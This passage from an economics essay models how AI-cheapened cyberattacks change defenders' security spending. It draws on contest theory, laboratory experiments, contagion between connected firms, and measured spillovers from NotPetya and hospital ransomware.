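As v₁ grows from 50 to 100, attacks get stronger, but it is still worthwhile for the defenders to increase their effort. Beyond 100, the attacker's advantage is so large that another unit of protection does little to change the odds, so the defenders reduce their effort. Their chance of stopping the attacker falls across the whole range.

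This makes security budgets hard to interpret. In this model, defenders can spend less after AI makes attacks cheaper even though they coordinate perfectly and none of them can free-ride, so a fall in spending does not by itself show free-riding. Higher spending does not prove that security has improved either, since the move from 50 to 100 raises effort by an eighth while the chance of a breach rises from a third to a half.

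The attacker's spending can also be a misleading measure of the threat, because it can fall while the chance of a successful attack rises. Suppose v₁ is 100 and the price of a unit of attack effort falls from 1 to 0.25. The attacker buys 64 units instead of 25, but its spending falls from 25 to 16, and its chance of success rises from 50% to 80%.

AI can also lower the cost of protection. If both sides' costs halve, v₁ and v₂ both double, so the defenders' chance of holding, v₂/(v₁ + v₂), stays the same. Each side buys twice as many units at half the price, so its total spending doesn't change either. If the price of attack effort falls to a quarter of its old level while the price of protection falls only to half, the defenders' chance drops from 50% to 33%. Cheaper defensive tools therefore improve the odds only if defenders' costs fall by a larger proportion than attackers' costs. Paarporn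 and Marden's formula leads to the same conclusion because it depends on the ratio of the two budgets.

### Unequal defenders

Defenders rarely have equal stakes. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that when stakes differ, the defender who values the prize least determines everyone's effort, much as the defender with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost did when the attacker did not react. In the example of the bank, the hospital and the utility, the stakes are now 160, 100 and 40, and v₁ is 100. The second column shows what would happen if one decision-maker chose for all three, counting their combined stake of 300 and bearing a cost of 3 for each unit of common effort.

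| | Each decides alone | The three act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each defender | 8.2 | 25.0 |
| Attacker's effort | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Chance of holding | 29% | 50% |
| Bank's net gain | 37.6 | 55.0 |
| Hospital's net gain | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| Utility's net gain | 3.3 | −5.0 |
| Total | 61.2 | 75.0 |

When the defenders act as one, the utility is 8.3 worse off, so the others would have to compensate it, as with the print shop. The bank could cover the whole 8.3 and still come out 9.2 ahead, and the hospital would gain 4.6 without paying anything. The hospital therefore has a reason to let the bank pay. Although nobody can free-ride on the protection itself, the richer defenders can still free-ride on one another's contributions towards the utility's protection.

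The advantage of acting as one disappears when attacks become cheap enough. At v₁ = 200, the three defenders gain a net total of 33.3 whether they act as one or decide separately. Above that, they do worse by acting as one. At v₁ = 400, for example, if they decide separately, each puts in 3.3 units, and they hold only 9% of the time but gain a net total of 17.4. If they act as one, each puts in 16 units, and they hold 20% of the time but gain only 12.

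The attacker's response explains this. When the defenders put in 3.3 units each, the attacker puts in 33. If the attacker stayed at 33 while the defenders raised their effort to 16, they would repel the attack a third of the time and gain about 50 in total. Instead, the attacker increases its effort to 64, which removes most of that gain. An attacker with a great deal to win has little reason to mount a strong attack on a weakly defended group, and better protection can provoke one.

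Even so, the comparison doesn't show that the separate defenders protect themselves enough. A joint decision-maker that moves at the same time as the attacker can't make use of the attacker's reaction, but one that sets a visible level of protection first can. At v₁ = 400 it would choose 6.3 units per defender, hold 12.5% of the time and gain 18.8 in total. By this standard, the utility's 3.3 units are too few and the 16 units too many. With these three stakes, separate decisions lead to less protection than the best visible level, whatever the attacker's stake.

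The result is less one-sided when defenders have equal stakes. The next table compares simultaneous choice with the case where defenders set their protection first, using v₂ = 100 for every defender.

| v₁ | Effort if both sides choose together (chance of holding) | Best visible effort (chance of holding) | Gain per defender from moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.2 (67%) | 50.0 (100%) | 5.6 |
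| 100 | 25.0 (50%) | 25.0 (50%) | 0 |
| 400 | 16.0 (20%) | 6.3 (12.5%) | 2.3 |

Defenders put in too little effort when the attacker has little to gain, since a strong visible defence would deter the attack altogether, and too much when the attacker has a lot to gain. Cheaper attacks can therefore move defenders from too little effort to too much, at least when the defenders are equals.

This conclusion has two limits. First, these totals include only the defenders' own losses. If a breach at the utility also harms households, the lower breach rate may justify more protection even though the defenders would prefer less. Second, the result holds only if the attacker adjusts its effort to the protection it meets. An intelligence agency pursuing a particular group may do so. A criminal who runs the same script against thousands of organisations probably doesn't study each one first, and in that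 case the defenders would get the full benefit of better protection because the attacker wouldn't respond by trying harder.

### Laboratory contests

Kovenock and colleagues tested a contest in which one defender protects four targets. They recruited 96 students at Purdue University, who played as attackers and defenders in randomly changing pairs. The instructions called the targets boxes and did not mention attack or defence. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four boxes. The attacker won either 40 or 80 tokens, depending on the round, for taking at least one. Both sides lost whatever they spent. Each student played 20 rounds at each attacker prize and changed roles halfway through.

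| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker won (predicted) | Attacker went for at most one box | Defender protected all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 51% (52%) | 54% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 68% (74%) | 51% | 84% |
| Auction, 40 | 33% (40%) | 89% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 68% (69%) | 81% | 62% |

In theory, doubling the attacker's prize has the same effect as halving the price of attack effort. As predicted, doubling the prize made attackers spend more and win more often under both rules. Defenders' average spending per box fell from 24.4 to 15.8 tokens under the auction rule but hardly changed under the lottery rule, where the theory predicted a fall from 16.1 to 13.1.

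Defenders also gave up at times, leaving all four boxes unprotected. With the larger prize, they did this in 12% of lottery rounds and 30% of auction rounds, somewhat less often than the 17% and 37.5% the theory predicts. These students had enough tokens to protect themselves and no other defender to rely on, so their decisions support the view that organisations may leave themselves exposed because they expect protection to be poor value.

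Under the lottery rule, the theory predicts that attackers will attack all four boxes every time, because each further token on the same box adds less to the chance of winning it than the one before. More than half the time, they attacked one box or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that concentrating on a single box came naturally to players who needed only one success. With players who spent wildly excluded, those who attacked one box earned less than those who spread their effort over four (3.8 tokens against 6.7 with the smaller prize). The difference almost vanished in the full sample. An automated attacker would not have this habit unless someone built it in, so the experiment may understate how widely AI-assisted attackers would spread their effort.

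Players on both sides spent more than predicted, by between 21% and 47% under the lottery rule. Such overspending is common in contest experiments, and possible reasons include mistakes and the pleasure of winning. In a related experiment by Deck and Sheremeta, the attacker fought the defender in a series of battles. Successful defence became less likely as the number of battles grew, as the theory predicts, but defenders chose to fight significantly more often than they should have. People may therefore surrender less readily than the theory predicts, especially if they dislike losing for reasons other than money.

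Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, had groups of three compete, with both sides under the same rule. Winning was worth 60 to one member of each group and 30 to each of the other two. Under the best-shot rule, the member with more at stake made most of the effort while the others free-rode. Under the weakest-link rule, there was almost no free-riding, and members made similar efforts, in line with the best equilibrium of 7.5 units each.

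That success contrasts with the earlier experiments, in which large weakest-link groups collapsed to the lowest effort. Groups of three need less mutual confidence than groups of fifteen, and having a rival may also have helped them focus. When the members' efforts were added together, everyone contributed more than predicted, including those predicted to contribute nothing. The distribution of stakes also mattered, even when the total was the same. A group with values of 90, 15 and 15 was more likely to beat one with values of 60, 30 and 30 under the best-shot rule, but more likely to lose under the weakest-link rule. So a sector in which one large company cares a lot about security and the others care little may defend a connected network worse than a sector with more even stakes.

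In *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016) put three attackers against three defenders. Each of the 276 participants played in one such match. In each round, they received 20 units of money and could put any amount of it into their group's pool. Contributions were lost whatever the outcome. If the attackers' pool was larger, the attackers divided whatever the defenders had kept, leaving the defenders with nothing. Otherwise, everyone kept what they had not contributed.

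In the basic version, attackers won 22.5% of the rounds, compared with a predicted 32%. They contributed less than predicted, while defenders contributed slightly more. The 22.5% figure can't serve as an estimate of how often cyberattacks succeed, because the attackers had to beat the defenders' combined effort, which is far harder than beating the weakest defender alone.

De Dreu and colleagues then tested what held the attackers back. In one experiment, members could pay to punish others in their own group. The share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23% to 13%, but the attackers won no more often. In another, members contributed in turn and could see earlier contributions, and the attackers' success rate rose from 20% to 35%. The attackers therefore struggled more to contribute heavily in the same round than to get members to contribute at all. An attacker who uses AI tools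 to do a team's work alone would not have this difficulty.

Sheremeta (2019), in *The Attack and Defense Games*, connects these results with the theory of group contests. He hypothesizes that defenders' individual interests are closer to the group's because they lose together, while attackers have stronger reasons to free-ride, but he says this needs more testing. The effect also depends on how much a breach at one defender harms the others. Defenders in De Dreu's experiments lost everything together, whereas a hospital that expects little harm from a breach at the bank has much less reason to contribute.

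Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns*, which analysed 24 rounds of the same kind of game played by each of 528 adults in single-sex groups. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time among men and 19% among women. Attackers won more often if their contributions varied widely from round to round, with heavy attacks between quiet spells. Rounds in which they contributed nothing were associated with weaker defence and larger takings from successful attacks. Defenders did better the more closely they adjusted their contributions to what the attackers had just done.

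## When one defender's protection helps or harms the others

In the group contests, all the defenders won or lost together. Suppose instead that the hospital and the print shop run separate networks, hold none of each other's data and buy nothing from each other. A breach at the print shop then doesn't harm the hospital, so they have no common good to protect and the group contest doesn't apply. Each faces the attacker alone, as the bank with its many servers did, and has reason to buy about the right amount of protection for its own network.

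Few organisations are isolated, so one defender's protection can help or harm others. It helps when there is contagion, meaning that a breach at one defender, or the damage from it, spreads to others. It also helps through deterrence, when protection makes attacking less profitable overall and some attackers give up. It harms other defenders through displacement, when protection at one target sends the attacker to another.

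### Contagion between two firms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses contagion through airlines' decisions about whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens all its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. A bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. The bag came from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either stop. Computer networks have a similar weakness, because an intruder who controls one machine can often reach the others from inside the network.

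Suppose the hospital and the bank each decide whether to buy protection for c. A breach costs the victim L = 1000. An unprotected firm has a p = 0.2 chance of suffering this loss in a direct attack. There is also a q = 0.3 chance that an intruder uses an unprotected firm to reach the other one and causes the same loss there. Protection stops every direct attack but does not stop an intruder who comes through the other firm. A firm can lose the 1000 only once.

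| Hospital's expected cost | Bank protected | Bank unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital protected** | c | c + 300 |
| **Hospital unprotected** | 200 | 440 |

The 440 consists of 200 from direct attacks and 240 from intruders who come from the bank. These intruders add to the hospital's loss only in the 80% of cases where a direct attack has not already caused it.

If the bank has protection, the hospital will pay up to 200 for its own, which is its full expected loss from direct attacks. If the bank has none, the hospital will pay only up to 140, because it has a 30% chance of losing the 1000 whatever it does, and its own protection helps only in the other 70% of cases. In general, the two limits are pL and p(1 − q)L.

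At a cost of 170, there are therefore two equilibria. If both firms buy protection, each spends 170 and neither wants to stop. If neither buys, each expects to lose 440, but neither would gain by buying alone, which makes this outcome a coordination failure. Each firm would buy if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to buy.

A different problem arises when protection costs 250. Neither firm buys it, whatever the other does, because direct attacks cost each firm only 200. Yet both would be better off if both bought it, since each would then pay 250 instead of losing 440. Kunreuther and Heal compare this case, which arises at any cost between 200 and 440, to the prisoner's dilemma. Even here, neither firm is free-riding, because each would be willing to pay more for protection if the other were protected. They underinvest because each ignores the harm that its own lack of protection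 does to the other.

### Contagion among many firms

Each additional unprotected firm gives intruders another route to the hospital. With nine other firms unprotected, the chance that no intruder reaches the hospital through any of them is 0.7⁹, or 4%. The hospital will then pay only about 8 for its own protection, and this amount approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

The result depends on the intruder being able to harm everyone. With ten airlines and the same p and q, an airline would still pay 147 for screening even if no other airline screened. A bomb explodes only once, so with more airlines, each one is less likely to receive the dangerous bag. Kunreuther and Heal call a computer virus a "public bad" because after harming one victim it is just as able to harm the next.

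The figure of 8 also depends on a high value of q. Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no larger than p in a computer network, since a machine must have a virus to pass it on, but the example allows for intruders who pass through the bank without damaging it. If q were 0.1, the hospital would pay 77 when all nine others were unprotected.

In the group of ten, any cost between 8 and 200 allows two equilibria, one where everyone buys protection and one where nobody does. At a cost of 170, the hospital must be 94% confident that each of the other nine will buy protection to justify buying its own, if they decide independently, compared with 50% for a single partner. Large groups in the weakest-link experiments faced much the same difficulty.

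If protection costs 50, a firm will buy it once no more than three others are unprotected, because protection is then worth at least 69 to that firm. A sector association that persuaded any six of the ten firms could therefore expect the other four to follow out of self-interest. Kunreuther and Heal relate this to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on tipping, where a change spreads by itself after enough people have made it.

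Barriers between networks help too. Kunreuther and Heal note that a fire in an apartment building usually damages only the nearest floors, so a resident's sprinklers are worth more than if any fire could spread through the whole building. If intruders could reach the hospital through only two of the nine other firms, the hospital would pay 98 for protection even if both were unprotected.

AI could change these incentives in either direction. Tools that cut the cost of protection from 170 to 100 would solve the pair's coordination problem, because each firm would buy protection whatever the other did. The group of ten would still have both equilibria. AI may also help attackers break in and move between networks, and these more dangerous attacks can make a defender less willing to protect itself. If p rose to 0.3 and q to 0.6, the hospital would pay up to 300 for protection if the bank were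 protected. If the bank were unprotected, the hospital would pay only up to 120, which is less than before.

### Protection that also stops intruders from partners

An airline's baggage screening doesn't protect it from bags that come from other airlines, but a vaccine protects a person from infection by anyone. Kunreuther and Heal point out that this reverses the incentive. The more other people have had the vaccine, the less reason a person has to get it.

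The same reversal occurs in the example if the hospital's protection also stops intruders who come from the bank.

| What the protection stops | Most the hospital will pay if the bank is protected | Most it will pay if the bank is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks only | 200 | 140 |
| Direct attacks and intruders from the bank | 200 | 440 |

Free-riding is now possible. If protection costs 300, one firm buys it and the other does not, because the first firm's purchase cuts the second firm's expected loss from 440 to 200. This is also the cheapest outcome for the two firms together, at a total of 500, compared with 600 if both buy protection and 880 if neither does. If protection costs 500, it is underprovided, because neither firm buys it even though one purchase would save the two firms a total of 180.

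An AI audit of the bank's internet-facing software protects mainly against direct attacks, while monitoring inside its network may also catch an intruder who has logged in with a hospital employee's password. Connected defenders are therefore a weakest-link group only to the extent that their tools miss intruders who come through partners. As the tools get better at catching these intruders, the defenders' problem shifts from coordination to free-riding.

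Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model contagion among institutions and find no coordination failure. Each firm chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, and its best choice does not depend on what the others choose. Suppose that a software supplier and its three customers would each lose 40 to direct attacks without any prevention, and that prevention at level x costs 50x². Each firm adds prevention until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which happens at 0.4. But a breach at the supplier also spreads to the customers, so each customer loses up to another 12 if the supplier has no prevention, and less as the supplier adds more. Full prevention at the supplier would therefore save the four firms 76 in total, not just the supplier's own 40, and the supplier's best level for the group is 0.76. Breaches at the customers do not spread, so their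 best level is still 0.4.

Nagaraj and Lee show that each firm's shortfall is proportional to its reach, meaning the harm a breach there can do to others along all the paths through the network. They conclude that talks among firms cannot eliminate the shortfall, because there is no better equilibrium for them to agree on.

Nagaraj and Lee disagree with Kunreuther and Heal largely because their models combine losses differently. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a firm already ruined by an intruder who came through a partner loses nothing more in a direct attack, whereas Nagaraj and Lee add expected losses together. If losses also added up in the example of the hospital and the bank, the hospital would pay 200 for protection against direct attacks whatever the bank did, and the coordination problem would disappear. Losses probably add up when each intruder steals different data or causes a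 separate outage. They overlap more when a single attack can destroy everything on the network.

### Measured harm to others

The largest measured spillovers come from NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 against organisations in Ukraine. It entered through accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting and spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Microsoft had already patched the flaw that helped NotPetya spread, but the malware could infect one unpatched computer, collect the passwords in its memory and use them to enter patched computers. A subsidiary that had installed the patch could therefore still be infected through one that had not, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model.

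Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, traced the damage from NotPetya through supply chains. They identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that it hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The eight reported costs of about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, their customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much, because they could not get goods and services on time.

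The companies that NotPetya hit bore only about a fifth of the combined loss to them and their customers. If the same proportions held for the next attack, a supplier that ignored its customers' losses would turn down any safeguard that cost more than a fifth of the damage it prevented. The loss to society may have been smaller than these figures suggest, since competitors may have picked up some of the customers' lost sales.

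Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or their customers' customers. The customers that suffered most had few alternative suppliers. Protecting their own networks better would not have prevented these losses, but a second supplier might have.

After NotPetya, customers were more likely to drop the suppliers it had hit and to form relationships with other suppliers. The threat of losing customers gives a supplier some reason to consider its customers' losses before an attack, so the spillover is smaller than the four-to-one ratio implies. But this threat probably has little effect on suppliers that customers cannot easily replace, and breaches of those suppliers do the most harm.

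Hospitals also suffer from attacks on their neighbours. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments near a health care organisation that was under a month-long ransomware attack. The attack did not affect the departments' own systems, but visits to the two departments rose 15%, from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More patients came by ambulance, waits grew longer, and more people left without being seen.

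*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024), a wider study of attacks on California hospitals from 2014 to 2020, found a smaller effect. Chief Healthcare Executive (2024) reported that the eight attacks studied disrupted 15 hospitals, and that emergency visits at nearby hospitals were higher for up to four weeks while admissions did not change significantly. The increase in visits was at most 7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*. The 15% is therefore probably more than a typical attack would cause.

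Even a modest increase in visits can matter to patients who need urgent treatment. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. At facilities near an attacked hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. Such cardiac arrests are uncommon, so the percentages are probably based on few patients. Neither hospital would normally account for such harm in its security budget, because the patients bear it.

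These studies support the premise that a breach at one defender harms others, and they show that much of the harm falls on people and firms whose own systems were not breached.

### Deterrence

Protection can help strangers by making crime less rewarding. The best evidence comes from Lojack, a hidden device that helps the police find stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have it, so it doesn't make a particular car less likely to be stolen. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, could therefore count any fall in thefts as a benefit to car owners in general.

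NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car thefts fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack was introduced. Ayres and Levitt estimated that one more device in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. Owners who installed Lojack received less than 10% of the total benefit, so too few people bought it.

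*Attack, defense, and the market for protection* (Fabrizi, Lippert and Rodrigues-Neto, 2016) applies similar reasoning to a large population of attackers and defenders. The attackers cannot see who has protection, and they lose something when an attack fails. As more defenders buy protection, more attacks fail and some attackers give up. Each defender is then willing to pay less for protection, because there are fewer attackers and fewer unprotected defenders through whom an attack could spread.

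A simple version shows how this leads to free-riding. Suppose attackers drop out in proportion to the share of defenders with protection, so half the attackers remain active when half the defenders are protected. An unprotected defender's chance of harm is the share of attackers still active multiplied by the share of defenders who are unprotected. Protection costs 12.5, and the defenders' possible losses are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

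If nobody else had protection, an unprotected defender would be certain to suffer harm, so the 87.5% of defenders with more than 12.5 to lose would want to buy it. But as more defenders buy protection, the danger to the rest falls. In equilibrium, only half buy it, and the others face a 25% chance of harm. A defender with 50 to lose is indifferent, since 25% of 50 is 12.5, the price of protection. The 37.5% of defenders with between 12.5 and 50 to lose are free-riding, because they would buy protection if the others did not.

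The total cost per defender, counting both protection and losses, would be lowest if about 60% of defenders were protected. It would then be 8.8 instead of 9.4. The loss from free-riding is small in this example, though it would be larger if breaches also harmed customers or patients. Fabrizi and colleagues prove more generally that a market for protection does not reach the efficient outcome, whether one firm sells protection or several compete.

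They also point out that protection becomes cheaper to provide when fewer attackers are active, because there are fewer kinds of attack to guard against. A new customer for an AI monitoring service may therefore lower the cost of serving existing customers by reducing the number of active attackers.

Deterrence works only if attackers lose something when they fail. A car thief whom the police trace through Lojack may go to prison, but Guo and colleagues pointed out that an AI-assisted attacker loses little by failing. Hidden monitoring may therefore help other defenders less than Lojack helps other car owners. The two are more comparable when detection leads to arrests or reveals an exploit that was expensive to prepare.

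### Displacement and overinvestment

Protection that attackers can see may instead shift attacks to others. Ayres and Levitt give the examples of barbed-wire fences and deadbolt locks, which may send burglars to houses without them. On the internet, an attacker can often scan a server to learn which version of a program it runs, so an installed patch is usually visible. Monitoring inside the network is much harder to see from outside.

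Suppose an attacker will attack either the school or the print shop, and a successful attack costs the victim 100. An attack on an unprotected target always succeeds. Visible protection costs 30 and halves the chance of success. The attacker chooses the unprotected target if only one is protected, and otherwise picks at random. Each cell gives the print shop's expected cost, then the school's.

| | School protected | School unprotected |
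|---|---|---|
| **Print shop protected** | 55, 55 | 30, 100 |
| **Print shop unprotected** | 100, 30 | 50, 50 |

Each defender is better off buying protection whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then expects to lose 55, including the cost of the protection, compared with 50 if neither had bought it. Protection reduces their combined expected attack losses from 100 to 50, but they spend 60 on it because each wants to avoid being the easier target.

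If the attacker could not see the protection, neither would buy it. It would cost the print shop 30 and save it only 25, half of its expected loss of 50. The tool is therefore worth buying only when attackers can see it, although it stops the same share of attacks either way.

Displacement is weaker when the networks are connected, because an attacker blocked by the print shop may still get into its network through the school's. It is also weaker when attacks take few resources, because an attacker who can try both targets doesn't have to choose between them.

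*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) models both contagion and an attacker who chooses where to strike. It shows that some defenders in a network can invest too much in protection, even without displacement. Economists had generally presumed that defenders invest too little, because protection at one benefits the others. In the model, one defender's investment reduces the need for another's, as with vaccination, so when some invest too little, others may respond by investing more than they should.

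In the total-effort example, the bank spent too much because the hospital could have supplied the same protection for half the price. The two together still had too little protection.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that defenders are certain to underinvest only under two conditions. First, the cost of protection must rise steeply enough with each further unit, which probably matters because it discourages any one defender from doing far more than its share. Second, the network must either be symmetric, so that every defender has a similar position in it, or have few short loops, so that a defender's partners are rarely linked to one another. Real networks may well not meet these conditions. For example, a few cloud and software companies have far more connections than their customers.

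When the attacker strikes where it will do the most damage, defenders have a further reason to overinvest, because a defender that protects itself better moves the attack to another part of the network. Defenders invest too much overall only if this effect is stronger than the benefit they bring one another by limiting contagion.

An AI defensive tool can create several of these links at once. The table therefore shows the effect of each link on its own.

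| Link between defenders | Effect of one defender's protection on others | Private spending compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None: the breach and its damage stay with the victim | None | About right |
| Contagion, with protection against direct attacks only | Helps them and can make them willing to pay more | Too low, because of uncounted harm or coordination failure |
| Contagion, with protection against intruders from partners too | Helps them and makes them willing to pay less | Often too low in total, with free-riding, though some defenders may spend too much |
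| Damage that spreads without the intruder, as to customers or patients | Helps them, though they cannot prevent the harm by protecting their own networks | Too low |
| Deterrence through protection that attackers cannot see | Helps them and makes them willing to pay less | Too low, with free-riding |
| Displacement through protection that attackers can see | Harms them by sending attackers their way | Too high |

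## How cheaper attacks change who gets attacked

When attacks become cheaper, an attacker may be able to try both the school and the print shop instead of choosing between them. This changes how one defender's protection affects the others. Cheaper attacks also change which organisations are worth attacking.

### The attacker's targeting rule

For an attacker who wants money, a target is worth trying if the chance of success, s, times the gain, G, exceeds the attack cost, C:

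sG > C

If an attack costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance of success, it would lose money on average against any target that would yield less than $100,000. If the cost falls to $100, that threshold falls to $1,000. A print shop that could pay a $20,000 ransom didn't need any protection at the old cost, but it is worth attacking at the new one.

A campaign against many targets also has a one-off cost, such as the cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit. The attacker launches the campaign if the sum of sG − C over all the targets exceeds this cost. Suppose the exploit costs $200,000 and each attempt has a 10% chance of yielding $20,000. If each attempt costs $1,500, the attacker nets $500 per target on average and needs more than 400 targets to profit. If each attempt costs $100, 106 targets are enough. Cheaper attempts can thus make it worthwhile to write exploits for software that few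 organisations use.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, stresses that the cost of an attack must include turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs accomplices who receive the money and forward it irreversibly, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. If collecting the money costs M for each successful breach, the rule becomes s(G − M) > C. With M at $3,000, a target that would yield $2,000 is not worth attacking even if attempts are free.

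The rule uses the attacker's gain, which may be far smaller than the victim's loss. The WannaCry malware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, but according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. The rule also leaves out attackers who want secrets, disruption or revenge, so a water utility with little money may still have reason to worry about a hostile state.

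Protection can make a target unprofitable by lowering s, but as attacks get cheaper, it takes much more protection to do so.

| Attack cost | Smallest gain worth pursuing at a 10% chance of success | Chance of success at which attackers stop trying a $50,000 target |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 2% |
| $100 | $1,000 | 0.2% |

A firm that could once put attackers off with ordinary precautions may now have to expect regular attempts and try to make them fail.

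### Why most weak targets used to escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users came to no harm even though they ignored most security advice. Estimates at the time were that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year, far fewer than if attackers had found and used everyone's weakest link. Their explanation is that someone who attacks people in bulk earns the average return over all of them, including the many on whom the attack fails.

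Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password. A program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers try it, they all reach the same account and must split the money. If the account holds $100, each attacker earns a millionth of a dollar per person tried. A dog's name is a terrible password, but too few people can be exploited this way for any attacker to make a living from it.

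Careless users therefore benefit from other people's care, which Florêncio and Herley call free-riding. The same can happen among firms. Suppose a campaign costs $200,000 to prepare and almost nothing per target, and each breach yields $1,000. The campaign is profitable only if more than 200 firms are vulnerable. If only 150 out of 10,000 are, nobody launches it. Those 150 firms are free-riding in the strict sense, because if the others dropped their protection, the campaign would go ahead and the 150 would need protection of their own. If AI cuts the cost of preparation to $50,000, the campaign becomes profitable once more than 50 firms are vulnerable, so the 150 can no longer free-ride on the others' protection.

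An attacker could avoid this problem by identifying the vulnerable targets in advance, but Herley shows that this is hard. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker must then find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among people with breast cancer as among people without it. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the feature needs to be only five times as common. If they become 500 times cheaper, the attacker can attack everyone without selecting targets.

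The paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that only a tiny fraction of users ever see attacks that require effort for each user. A carefully researched email to one company's accountant used to be such an attack. With an AI system that does the research and writes the email, an attacker can send such messages to thousands of companies.

Florêncio and Herley were writing about consumers, and firms usually have more to steal. A shortage of capable attackers protected many firms. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) attributes the clearest statement of this argument to the computer scientist Adam Chlipala. A small number of experts spent their time on the software whose flaws sold for the most, so most other software was safe because it wasn't worth their time. Automated searches for flaws remove the protection that this scarcity of expert time provided.

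*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a former professional in the field, applies the same reasoning to the databases, routers and printers found in every regional bank and hospital chain. A criminal could make good money by attacking them, but the best people could make more from a reliable browser exploit. For instance, an expert who can earn $1 million from a month's work on a browser will turn down $200,000 for a month's work on hospital software. If AI agents do the work, nobody has to choose between the two. The essay predicts that attackers will stop picking targets carefully and aim at everything.

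The hospital in this example was safe because attackers were short of time, not because other defenders spent money on security, so it was not free-riding. If the bank had cut its security budget, the hospital would have been no worse off, and perhaps safer, because the bank would have been an easier target.

Chlipala also argues that cheaper discovery of flaws helps defenders, because software makers can search their own code before they release it. He recommends that they also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which can permanently rule out a whole category of flaws. Sistany agrees but thinks that old systems, which Chlipala leaves for later work, are the larger part of the problem. Searching code before release requires control over its development, and a proof requires code written to a specification. Most software now in use meets neither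 condition, and Sistany expects replacing it to take a decade or so, while attackers can exploit cheaper discovery immediately.

### Scarce attempts and nearly free ones

Suppose there are 1,000 firms like the school and the print shop. As before, a successful attack costs the victim 100. An attack on an unprotected firm always succeeds, and visible protection costs 30 and halves the chance of success. Attackers try each firm at most once, starting with the unprotected ones, and their time and money limit how many they can try.

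| Attempts attackers can make | Cost per firm if none has protection | Expected loss the first firm to buy protection avoids | Cost per firm if all have protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 30.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 800 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 80 |

With ten attempts and no firm protected, each firm expects to lose only 1, so none will pay 30 for protection. But if all the others had protection, the remaining firm would be certain to be attacked, so it would pay. It is therefore an equilibrium for every firm to buy protection and also for none to, although the firms' total costs are about thirty times higher when they all buy it.

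With 500 attempts, every firm buys protection and all end up worse off than if none had, as the school and the print shop did. With 800 attempts, firms still buy protection partly to send attackers elsewhere, but it now prevents enough damage to cover its cost.

With 1,000 attempts, attackers try every firm whether or not it is protected, so protection at one firm displaces no attacks and has no effect on the others. Protection saves its buyer 50 and costs 30, so every firm has good reason to buy it.

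A firm thus has a much stronger private incentive to buy protection when attackers make many attempts than when they make few, but the incentive peaks just before attackers can reach everyone. At that point, a firm that buys protection might still avoid being attacked at all. Once attackers can reach everyone, protection can only make an attack less likely to succeed.

This gives firms that used to ignore security a selfish reason to pay for it. But displacement was the only spillover that pushed spending too high. As it fades, firms still ignore the harm that their breaches do to partners, customers and patients, and nothing offsets that. Private spending can therefore rise a great deal and still fall further short of the optimum than before.

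Attempts will never be completely free. Herley points out that if they were, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would drown out all other traffic. Competition also limits how many attackers a target can support. If attackers can expect to take a total of $500 from a firm and each attempt costs $100, at most five can share the proceeds and break even. At $1 per attempt, 500 can. The firm may well be worse off with 500 attackers than with five, even though each of the 500 earns almost nothing.

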